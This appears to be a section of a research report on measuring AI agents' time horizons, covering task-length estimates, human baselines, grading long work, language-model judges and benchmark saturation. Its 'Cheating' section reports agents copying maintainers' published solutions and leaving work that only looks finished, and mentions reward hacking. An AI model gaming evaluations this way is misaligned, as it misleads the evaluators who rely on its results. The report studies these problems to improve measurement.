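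The expert has to imagine doing the work. This is fairly easy for a one-hour task, because most of the steps are clear from the instructions. In a month-long project, much of the time is spent on problems that nobody could foresee. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

An expert may also estimate the time for the wrong kind of worker. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on some of the easiest issues, the contractors took longer than estimated, and the estimates fell short by more than they did on harder issues.

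### Quality checks, time sheets and invoices

For some tasks, METR uses completion times from quality-checking runs, in which someone works through a new task to check that the instructions make sense and the scoring program works. These runs provide a real time without a separate baseline run. However, a tester who stops to report a broken file will take longer than a baseliner, and one who has seen the solution will be faster.

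Pay can distort the times too. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, an HCAST contributor says they had to recruit a tester for a task, and that both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. Nobody completed the task in a formal baseline, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the tester's report. The contributor vouches for the tester's honesty but doesn't trust the estimate, because METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

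Companies' project records look more promising for month-long tasks, because somebody has already done the work. Records from before about 2023 also show how long people took without AI, which is now hard to measure. But the people in these records usually knew the project already. If the ratios in METR's small test with contractors hold, a fix that took its maintainer ten hours might take a newcomer 50 to 180 hours. A program's change history shows when people saved their work, but not how long they spent thinking about it or whether they were also working on something else that week.

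Invoices are also hard to convert into hours because many freelancers charge a fixed price. A $12,000 invoice could represent 200 hours at $60 an hour or 80 hours at $150. Records also overrepresent projects that went well, since a company that abandons a project never learns how long it would have taken.

### Language models as estimators

A language model can read a task's instructions and predict how many hours a person would need. An evaluator can first test the model on tasks that people have been timed on, work out a correction for its typical error, and apply that correction to untimed tasks. This method costs little per task and applies the same standard to thousands of tasks.

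Almost no data exists for calibrating a model's time estimates on month-long tasks. A correction that works between ten minutes and ten hours may fail at 167 hours, about a month of work. Averaging 20 answers from the same model reduces random variation but leaves any bias. The model learned about project lengths from what people write, which includes many optimistic schedules, so its estimates may be too short. It may also give longer estimates for tasks it can't do itself, and those estimates would then partly measure difficulty for AI rather than how long people take.

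### Why agents' results can't supply the lengths

An evaluator could also infer a task's length from which agents solve it. The evaluator can estimate the task's difficulty with item-response theory, then look up how long people take on timed tasks of the same difficulty. If agents with 12-hour horizons solve an untimed task in half of their runs, this method gives it a length of 12 hours.

Using that length to measure agents is circular. The evaluator would find that agents with 12-hour horizons succeed half the time on a 12-hour task, but the task was rated at 12 hours because those agents succeed on it half the time. Suppose the task would really take a person 100 hours, and agents happen to be good at it. Their success should raise their measured horizon, but it can't if the task is rated at 12 hours. The opposite error could occur with a two-hour task that requires reading a crowded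 screen. If most agents failed, the evaluator might rate it at 40 hours, and the first agent that could read the screen well would seem able to do a week's work.

Item-response theory leads to the same conclusion. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the scale of AI difficulty is arbitrary. Someone could double every difficulty and add five, adjust the agents' abilities and the slope to match, and the model would fit the results equally well. The results can show which tasks are harder but not how many hours they take, so the hours have to come from people. Epoch AI's capability index avoids this problem by not using hours, but that also makes it harder to interpret.

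Estimating task lengths from old agents' results and using those lengths to measure new agents reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, so the tasks that were easy for old agents will mostly be easy for new ones. The method also gives only a minimum length for tasks that no agent has solved, which are the tasks an evaluator most needs to rate to measure longer horizons.

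Agents' results can still help find mistakes in the ratings. If a weak agent always solves a task rated at 18 hours, someone should check the rating. But correcting only the ratings that look surprising would pull the estimated lengths towards the agents' results, and the curve would then fit better than it should. Also rechecking a random sample of the other tasks would reduce this bias.

### How far off the estimates are

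The most direct way to test an estimate of a task's length is to time people on the task afterward. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared the two for tasks that had both an estimate and successful baselines (timed human attempts). About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, while 80% of single baselines were within a factor of about three. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore easily take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours, and about one estimate in five would be further off than that. By these figures, one baseline gives nearly as much information as two independent estimates, if neither method is biased.

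Korenblit, a data science student who re-analysed METR's raw data, used Barry's figure that about 60% of estimates come within a factor of three, whereas METR's spread would imply about 70%. Allowing for the larger error didn't change the results much. Korenblit also found that very slow baselines are more common than a log-normal distribution predicts, so averages of two or three attempts will sometimes be badly off.

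These tests only include tasks that somebody completed, but METR relies on estimates mainly for tasks that everyone failed or nobody tried. Its experts may be less accurate on those.

Even if estimates are right on average, the longest ones tend to be too long. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that take ten hours and 20 that take 40 hours, and 80% of the estimates are right, 10% are four times too high and 10% are four times too low. The evaluator will rate 26 tasks at 40 hours, but ten of those will actually take ten hours. There are more short tasks than long ones, so more tasks are put in the 40-hour group by mistake than are left out of it. METR thinks it has probably overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks for this reason.

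To see how much this matters, METR first capped task lengths at eight hours. The horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so huge overestimates can't be the main reason the horizons are long.

METR then tried SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more random error to the task lengths, records how the horizons change, and extends that trend backwards to zero error. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. A version of the curve with the same slope for all models gave a similar result, 7 hours 51 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. But the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed, so random errors seem to inflate mainly the newest horizons, which makes recent growth look faster than it was.

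### Failed attempts and averages

Even for tasks with baselines, the estimated length depends on how the evaluator combines the attempts. METR leaves out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The alternative is survival analysis, which counts each failure as a lower bound on the task's length. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

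Suppose one person finishes a task in six hours and another gives up after eight. METR's method ignores the failed attempt and gives six hours. If people's times typically vary by a factor of 2.3, survival analysis gives about ten hours. METR's reason for ignoring failures holds when someone misread the instructions and submitted a wrong answer, but not when someone ran out of time.

The type of average matters less. METR says that using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make its task lengths about 25% longer. An employer paying for many such tasks would want the ordinary average, because a few very slow workers add a lot to the total cost. The geometric mean is closer to how long a typical person takes. Either is defensible if the evaluator uses it throughout.

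METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis of November 2026 instead allowed for uncertainty from failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and rough estimates for tasks that nobody completed, and tested how this uncertainty affects horizons and doubling times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

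### Errors that change the growth rate

It may seem odd that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 while the doubling time stays almost the same. The explanation is that the growth rate depends only on ratios between horizons. Suppose the evaluator rates a task that really takes t hours at c · t^k hours. An agent whose real horizon is h will then have a measured horizon of c · h^k, and

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂ c + k · log₂ h

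A constant error (c) adds the same amount for every agent, so it doesn't affect growth. An error that depends on task length multiplies the growth rate by k, so the measured doubling time is the real one divided by k.

In the table, the real horizon doubles every four months. The second column shows the horizons when all task lengths are doubled. The last two columns use lengths that are correct for four-hour tasks, but each doubling of real length adds an error of 25% upwards in one column and 20% downwards in the other.

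| | Real horizon | All lengths twice too long | Longer tasks increasingly overestimated | Longer tasks increasingly underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| After 4 months | 8 hours | 16 hours | 10 hours | 6.4 hours |
| After 8 months | 16 hours | 32 hours | 25 hours | 10.2 hours |
| After 12 months | 32 hours | 64 hours | 62.5 hours | 16.4 hours |
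| Measured doubling time | 4 months | 4 months | 3.0 months | 5.9 months |

A constant error shifts the date at which agents appear to reach a given horizon by a fixed amount. At a doubling time of 131 days, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would bring the date forward by about six weeks, and a factor of 2.3 would move it by about five months. Counting failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, also has a nearly constant effect. Even if the increase were 28% for the oldest model and 47% for the newest, it would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth measured over the whole period.

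The time estimates in SWE-bench Verified may be an example of an error that depends on task length. Using these estimates, Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. They suggest that the estimates for easy issues were too low, which made weaker models' horizons too short and growth look faster. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because annotators would have had to rate one task as 100 times as long as another when it took contractors only ten times as long. The two sets of tasks probably differ in other ways.

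An error of this kind does less damage when the tasks cover a wide range of lengths. The range from one second to 30 hours spans almost 17 doublings. If the error built up to a factor of two over that range, it would add one doubling and make growth look about 6% faster. If the same error built up between one hour and 12 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, growth over that stretch would look 28% faster. The long-run trend is therefore much less sensitive to this error than any claim that progress has recently sped up.

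### What to expect for month-long tasks

For month-long tasks, an error that varies with task length is more likely than a constant one, because evaluators use different methods for short and long tasks. In TH1.1, about a fifth of tasks below eight hours have estimated lengths, compared with 84% of longer ones. If estimates were always double the true lengths and baselines were right, an agent whose real horizon grew from 4 to 16 hours would seem to go from 4 to 32. Growth would look 50% faster (three doublings instead of two) while horizons moved from the timed tasks to the estimated ones. After that, the measured growth rate would be right again, but the measured horizons would still be double the real ones. The best models passed eight hours in early 2026, so the measured acceleration around that time could partly be an error of this kind.

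There is some evidence against a large effect. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* removed all the estimated tasks from TH1 and found that the forecast date for month-long horizons barely moved. But the best horizons were then only an hour or two, and agents probably failed most of the estimated tasks whatever their exact length. That explanation doesn't apply to agents that solve many of those tasks.

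It is harder to say whether month-long estimates will be too high or too low. The longest estimates in a task suite tend to be too high, and so do the hours reported by people who earn more for reporting more. The planning fallacy makes estimates too low, and it probably has more effect on a month-long project than on an eight-hour task.

Even perfectly accurate project records could distort the trend. In the earlier example, the issue takes the owner 8 hours and a newcomer 40, while the project takes the owner 130 hours and a newcomer 162. The project is therefore about 16 times as long as the issue for the owner, but only about four times as long for a newcomer. If this pattern held throughout a suite, using owners' hours would halve the measured doubling time.

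The best way to check expert estimates for month-long tasks is to then time people on some of those tasks. If estimates and completion times vary as much as METR found on shorter tasks, two successful timed attempts at each of 12 tasks would be enough to detect that estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of two. This would take about 4,000 hours and cost $0.8 million to $1.4 million at METR's rates, not counting failed attempts.

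## Scoring long and open-ended work

It is often easy to check whether an agent has completed an hour-long task. A script that converts data files, for example, either produces the right files or doesn't. A month of work might produce a 20,000-line application, and two good engineers given the same instructions would write very different ones, so a scoring program designed for one may reject the other.

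Long projects also tend to succeed only in part. After a month of work, an agent might produce a database that answers every query correctly but loses data when the power fails. Nobody would notice this in ordinary use, so a reviewer has to know what to look for and have time to look. At 300 lines an hour, reading 20,000 lines of code takes 67 hours. Even after that review, whether the database passes depends on who will use it.

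### What tests miss

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a judge asks whether the work is usable as a whole. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions, but its code passed all of them in 38% of runs.

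METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, one per issue, and asked whether the project could adopt the code without substantial further work. None of the 15 was good enough, including four that had passed every test.

| Fault | In the 11 submissions that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
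| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Code hard to read or maintain, or similar | 64% | 50% |

One of the four submissions that passed the tests had a fault in its core function. The other kinds of fault were about as common in passing submissions as in failing ones. METR estimated that the passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole issue. At that ratio, a submission for a task that takes a work-month would need another 56 hours, though nobody has shown that the ratio holds for longer work.

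The sample is small, and an agent with an 18% chance of producing adoptable code would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 15 times. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and need strict standards, while a script for private use may not need documentation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and a newer one may well write the documentation. The score of zero is therefore a poor guide to current agents, but tests alone would still not reveal most of these faults.

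Counting only work that reviewers would accept can shorten a time horizon a lot. The hypothetical agent from earlier has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. If reviewers would reject a quarter of the work that passes its tests, at every task length, the agent's horizon for usable work is about 5.4 hours. If they would reject half, it has no 50% horizon, because it would have to pass the tests every time to produce usable work half the time.

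Maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests in a METR follow-up on SWE-bench, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. Maintainers are better judges than METR's staff because they know what their project needs. But each project has only a few of them, they can disagree with each other, and they may reject good code because they don't want the feature. A busy maintainer is also unlikely to spend 67 hours on a submission that nobody intends to use.

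### Rubrics

A rubric divides quality into separate questions so that graders apply the same standard. METR's five kinds of fault are a simple example. Writing a rubric for a whole project is harder, because the writer has to foresee what could go wrong, and many things can go wrong in a month of work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. They first tried detailed rubrics for individual projects, but found that an agent's work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

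Rubrics seem to work better on small pieces of work. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) applies one to short arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts on these topics often disagree about the conclusion but can still judge whether an argument is good. Raters give each argument seven scores between 0 and 1, including an overall score and scores for how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target, and whether its claims are correct.

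Four raters scored one argument against approval voting, in which people can vote for several candidates. Their scores for strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Raters who share a reservation may count it against either strength or centrality, so the separate scores can overstate how much they disagree. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise using the product of the two scores.

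The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset has grown to 1,461 arguments with 2,140 expert ratings, according to Epoch AI. A rating takes 5 to 15 minutes when the text is short. Checking that the raters agree takes longer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which four to six people rated about 50 arguments independently and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. If five people took part throughout, the discussion alone used about 45 minutes of expert time per argument. At that rate, a research report with 200 arguments would need 150 hours of expert time, which is almost a work-month.

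### Comparison with a professional's work

Graders can avoid defining quality by comparing the agent's work with a professional's. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method for tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and some take several weeks. For 220 of them, people from the same occupation ranked the results without being told who or what had produced them. They rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's results as good as the professional's or better, the highest share of any model tested.

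Each model produced three results per task and three people graded each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a working year of expert time. If grading time grows in proportion to the length of the work, comparing month-long results would take about 24 hours per comparison. Grading one model on fifty such tasks, with nine comparisons each, would take about 10,700 hours and cost over $2 million at the $200 an hour that METR has offered its baseliners. Unlike human baselines, grading has to be paid for again with every new model.

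The graders may also have guessed which results came from a model, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Presentation also affected the grades. Telling GPT-5 to check the layout and formatting of its work raised its win rate by five percentage points, partly because this removed black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. Clients would care about presentation too, so its effect on the grades isn't clearly a flaw.

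More fundamentally, a 50% win rate differs from a 50% success rate. Two equally good professionals would each lose about half of their comparisons, ignoring ties, even if clients would happily pay for all of the work. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to measuring success by asking whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job, and whether it satisfied the brief as well as the professional's version. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects, or about six.

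Length alone can't explain the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%. The freelance projects took people 28.9 hours on average (the median was 11.5, and the longest took more than 100), but they also included far more design, audio and video work, and were judged by a different standard.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The evaluators might agree much less often on work that is almost good enough, and most of an agent's results will be of that kind once it succeeds about half the time.

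Grading will probably also become more expensive at that point. The evaluators had a fixed time for each project and could reject bad work quickly, since one serious fault is enough. To accept a month's work responsibly, they would have to check all of it. Even with human graders, Mazeika and colleagues left out work that was hard to assess on their web platform, such as back-end programming (code for the parts of an application that users don't see), and work whose results take time to appear.

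### Language models as judges

A language model can grade thousands of results for little money. OpenAI trained one to compare GDPval results, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which relates the value of AI work on GDPval tasks to its energy use, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. The model's verdicts matched human experts' verdicts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

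What these errors do to a success rate depends on their direction. If a share s of an agent's work is really acceptable, the measured success rate is

measured rate = s · (1 − r) + (1 − s) · a

where r is the judge's chance of rejecting good work and a its chance of accepting bad work. Suppose both are 28%. An agent that really succeeds 10% of the time will seem to succeed 32% of the time, and one that really succeeds 90% of the time will score 68%. The weak agent looks far too good, and less than half of the improvement is visible.

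Some judges are mainly too lenient. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) has language models look for counterexamples to definitions and then repair the definitions. In a sample of 60 counterexamples, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60%, while five human raters accepted 32% on average. The counterexamples came from Opus playing against itself, so Opus was judging counterexamples it had produced itself. The human raters disagreed among themselves, though less than they would have by chance.

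An evaluator who knows a and r can correct the measured rate with the formula. Experts have to grade a sample of the same work to find these values. Estimating a judge's agreement with experts to within five percentage points takes about 310 comparisons, which is practical for hour-long tasks. For month-long tasks that each take 24 hours to grade, the comparisons would take about 7,400 hours. The judge would still save money if the same correction held for later models, but a new model may make mistakes that are new to the judge.

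### Cheating

Undetected cheating inflates scores, as a lenient judge does. Besides the reward hacking described earlier, an agent may copy a published answer. In METR's study of the 18 issues, hiding the tests stopped the agent from writing code that worked only for those tests. But both projects are public, and in several runs the agent found the maintainers' own solution online. METR threw out those runs, checked the other runs on the same issues by hand, and found a few more cases. Month-long tasks based on existing software carry the same risk.

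Cheating inflates measured success rates most on long tasks, because agents fail those more often. If 10% of the runs that would otherwise fail end in an undetected cheat, the agent with the 12-hour horizon appears to have a 15.5-hour horizon. On a month-long task of 167 hours, its success rate rises from 9% to 18%, so half of its apparent successes are false. A few successes on month-long tasks are therefore very weak evidence of ability until somebody has checked them for cheating.

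Only the apparent successes need this check, which keeps the cost down. Fifty month-long tasks with six runs each and a 50% pass rate would produce 150 apparent successes. If a reviewer spends half a day on each, the work takes 600 hours and costs $120,000 to $210,000 per model at METR's rates for baseliners. A language model can read the records first and flag suspicious runs, but people still have to check some of the runs it doesn't flag to find out how many it misses. Human graders can also make mistakes, since an agent can leave work that looks finished but isn't.

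### Do suites overstate ability on other work?

The faults that tests miss would matter less if agents were equally good at everything. Many researchers suspect that they are best at exactly the kind of work that programs can score. The argument has three premises:

1. Evaluators build their suites from tasks that a program can score.
2. AI companies train their models on tasks that a program can score.
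3. This training improves performance on such tasks more than on other work.

If all three are true, a suite overstates what agents can do elsewhere.

The first premise is sound. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that Kwa and colleagues list automatic scoring as one of the systematic differences between their tasks and real ones.

Good evidence supports the second as well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* calls this the standard explanation of why agents can convert a large program to another language in a week but struggle with novel research. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the HCAST paper describes every task, so a company that wanted a longer horizon could buy or generate similar ones for training. This would be easy,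 but that doesn't show that any company did it.

The third premise is the uncertain one, because skills can carry over. A model that learns to debug code may also become better at finding the mistake in an argument. Agents improved at about the same rate on METR's messier tasks as on the tidy ones. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines LMCA with two other tests, has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

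Still, there is evidence that models do worse on open-ended and real work than on benchmark tasks. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, though people disagree about what the difference means.

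The only estimate of the gap's size is an informed guess. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and sees no sign that the gap is growing quickly. At a doubling time of 131 days, a gap of that size equals about four to seven months of progress.

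### The factor of 20

Greenblatt's main claim is that horizons seem to be around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas than on METR's suite. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four, and thinks a factor well above 100 is plausible. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite is 12 hours, so one 20 times longer would be 240 hours, or almost one and a half work-months. For March 2026, Greenblatt estimated a horizon of between a month and several years on these easily verified tasks, and a much shorter one at 90% reliability.

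This seems puzzling, since METR's tasks are also easy to score, but an agent can't always check its work as it goes on a task that the evaluator can check. Greenblatt sorts tasks into three groups: those that agents can easily check themselves, those that only the company or evaluator can readily check, and those that are harder to check. On tasks in the first group, an agent can write and run its own tests, see what is wrong and keep going, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. The company can also easily train on these tasks. Greenblatt thinks the step from the first group to the second is much larger than the step from the second to the third.

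If that is right, the selection argument is incomplete. METR's suite would modestly overstate agents' ability on open-ended work and greatly understate their ability on the software tasks that suit them best.

It can also mislead anyone who builds month-long tasks. The long projects that are easiest to score, such as copying an existing program whose output can serve as the answer key, are often the ones where agents can check their own work. A suite that combined ordinary short tasks with long tasks of this kind would show a sudden jump in horizons when agents reached the long ones. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

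The evidence for the factor is limited. Greenblatt set up a system of agents and gave it two software projects that would take people an estimated 3 to 30 years. With one or two hours of written guidance and some reminders to keep going, it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. Greenblatt doesn't say what the projects were, and nobody timed a person on them. The code quality was low, so a maintainer might have rejected much of the work. On a hard AI research problem with results that were easy to check, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding good ideas.

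A commenter on the forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* questions whether the tasks are long at all. If a program comes with tests and a working original, a large team could finish the project even if each person fixed only one failing test and left. The commenter would measure the horizon by how long each person needs to stay, and suspects that this is a few days or a week for these projects. Greenblatt replied that this was reasonably likely, but that an agent with a one-week horizon in this sense might be much more useful than one with an ordinary one-week horizon, because it could apply far more labour to the problem.

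The objection is good, and it is close to METR's own splitting test. Accepting it would remove much of the factor of 20 without making the agents' work less impressive. Another commenter criticizes one of Greenblatt's examples, a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that Claude wrote almost on its own. The commenter says the compiler handled only the easier parts of the job and was over 100,000 times slower than an established one. A test that checked only whether the output was correct would have missed the slowness.

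### METR's judgement tasks

METR's report of November 2026 included two tasks that depend on judgement. The first was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but the models had improved. Newsroom America reports that METR judged newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently reach that bar and still not be worth using. METR's researchers are well placed to judge the designs because they would be the ones to use them, but an outside group would find it hard to repeat their scoring.

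In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used LMCA for this kind of test when it examined Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. The LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts'. Because the experts don't fully agree, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85. They put the limit on the wider index at around 91, and the best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. They loosely expect models to start reaching LMCA's limit in about a year.

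The older Claude Opus 4, for example, overrated a failed objection to an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave the objection an overall score of 0 or 0.05, while Opus 4 rated its strength at 0.9.

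These scores call for some caution. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so the scores partly measure agreement with one person's judgement. In the earlier version of the dataset, the long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong and those by models were often weak, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the style. Rating someone else's paragraph is also a very different task from deciding what to work on for a month.

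Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. Part of the problem is that evaluators have limited time. METR (2026) had ten business days, or about 80 working hours, of access to Mythos 5.1 for its September evaluation, and its small set of tests included one open-ended research task that ends in a written report. A reviewer who needed 24 hours to judge a month-long piece of work could judge three in that time.

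## What a task suite can show near its longest tasks

Results from three month-long tasks are weak evidence about an agent's success rate. Even if the agent succeeded at all three, its true rate could be as low as 37%, and nobody could tell whether its horizon was one month or ten. Every task suite eventually reaches a ceiling, where agents solve so many of its longest tasks that the results no longer show how capable they are.

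The ceiling on an ordinary benchmark is easy to see because scores cluster near the maximum. Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Since 2024 the best models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, and they can't go much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A time horizon has no maximum, so the estimate keeps rising instead of leveling off, and its uncertainty rises faster than the estimate does.

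### Why the curve needs failures

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks of about the same length, once each, and solves them all. The lowest success rate p that fits this result with 95% confidence is given by

pⁿ = 0.05

An agent with a success rate below about 55% would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of solving all of five tasks. For ten tasks, the corresponding rate is about 74%. Solving every task doesn't put an upper limit on an agent's success rate, since an agent that never fails would also solve them all.

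The table applies this to five 30-hour tasks, about the longest in TH1.1, and to three hypothetical agents whose curves have a slope of 0.6.

| Agent's 50% horizon | Chance of solving one 30-hour task | Chance of solving all five | Chance of solving exactly three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-week (40 hours) | 56% | 6% | 34% |
| One work-month (167 hours) | 82% | 36% | 18% |
| Ten work-months (1,670 hours) | 97% | 86% | 0.8% |

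A perfect score is some evidence that the agent isn't the work-week one, but it doesn't reliably show which of the other two it is. Two failures are much more informative, because the ten-month agent would fail exactly two of the five tasks only about once in 120 attempts at the set.

METR's curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope. Successes on short tasks and failures on long ones constrain both. As failures on long tasks disappear, the regression still produces a horizon by extending the curve past the longest task until it reaches 50%. The distance it extends depends on the slope, which is now estimated mostly from shorter tasks. If an agent succeeds on 74% of 30-hour tasks, a slope of 0.6 implies a horizon of about 100 hours, and a slope of 1.2 implies about 55 hours.

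### How TH1.1 reached its ceiling

The confidence intervals on TH1.1 show that agents are nearing the limit of what the suite can measure. The first four rows come from METR's release of the suite in January 2026, and the last is the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra discussed in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Horizon divided by lower end | Upper end divided by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
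| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The lower side of the interval hardly changes from model to model. The upper side more than doubles with Opus 4.6, which succeeded on over 80% of the suite's tasks. Going from 5.3 to 66 hours takes 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time.

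The interval is lopsided because of how METR computes it, a method called bootstrapping. A program builds a new suite by drawing task families at random from the old one, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. TH1.1 has 79 families. If only three of them contain long tasks that an agent fails, almost 5% of the draws will leave out all three. The top 2.5% of horizons can then all come from suites in which the agent fails no long task, in which case the upper end of the interval depends on little besides the assumed curve.

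Near a suite's longest tasks, a single task can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less could have moved the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours, the figure Becker remembered, to something like eight or 20 hours.

In METR's March analysis, leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, reduced the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other models changed by only 5 to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few RE-Bench problems, including one where Opus 4.5 had failed every run and Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and the high scores seem legitimate because Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR therefore had no reason to discard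 the scores, but an evaluator who had chosen from the start to use only private tasks would have published a horizon 40% shorter.

Failures on very easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better. This happens because easy tasks affect the slope of the fitted curve. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a slope of 0.6 gives a 1 in 300 chance of failing a one-minute task, while a slope of 1 gives about 1 in 13,000. A few careless mistakes on easy tasks therefore make the curve flatter, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Enough failures on long tasks would prevent this. METR saw a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon was closest to the length of the suite's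 longest tasks.

An error in METR's own fitting had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026 the program penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

The published interval covers the choice of tasks but not the choice of curve or errors in the task lengths. METR fitted about ten other curves to the Opus 4.6 results, and the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gives every model the same slope, and it puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over eight hours. METR's standard curve gives 5 hours 20 minutes, the bottom of the original interval, when it uses only private tasks and corrects for noisy task lengths. Most of the defensible changes METR tried shortened the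 horizon. The long upper side of the interval reflects missing tasks and doesn't make 12 hours a cautious estimate.

METR said in its February progress report that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, a few weeks after its release. On 8 May 2026, with its first result for Claude Mythos Preview, METR published the notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR described readings in that range as "unstable and less meaningful" than those where it has more tasks. METR no longer gives precise estimates above 16 hours. As in the five-task example above, even an agent that solved all five tasks would only have shown that its success rate was above 55%.

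### Lower and upper bounds

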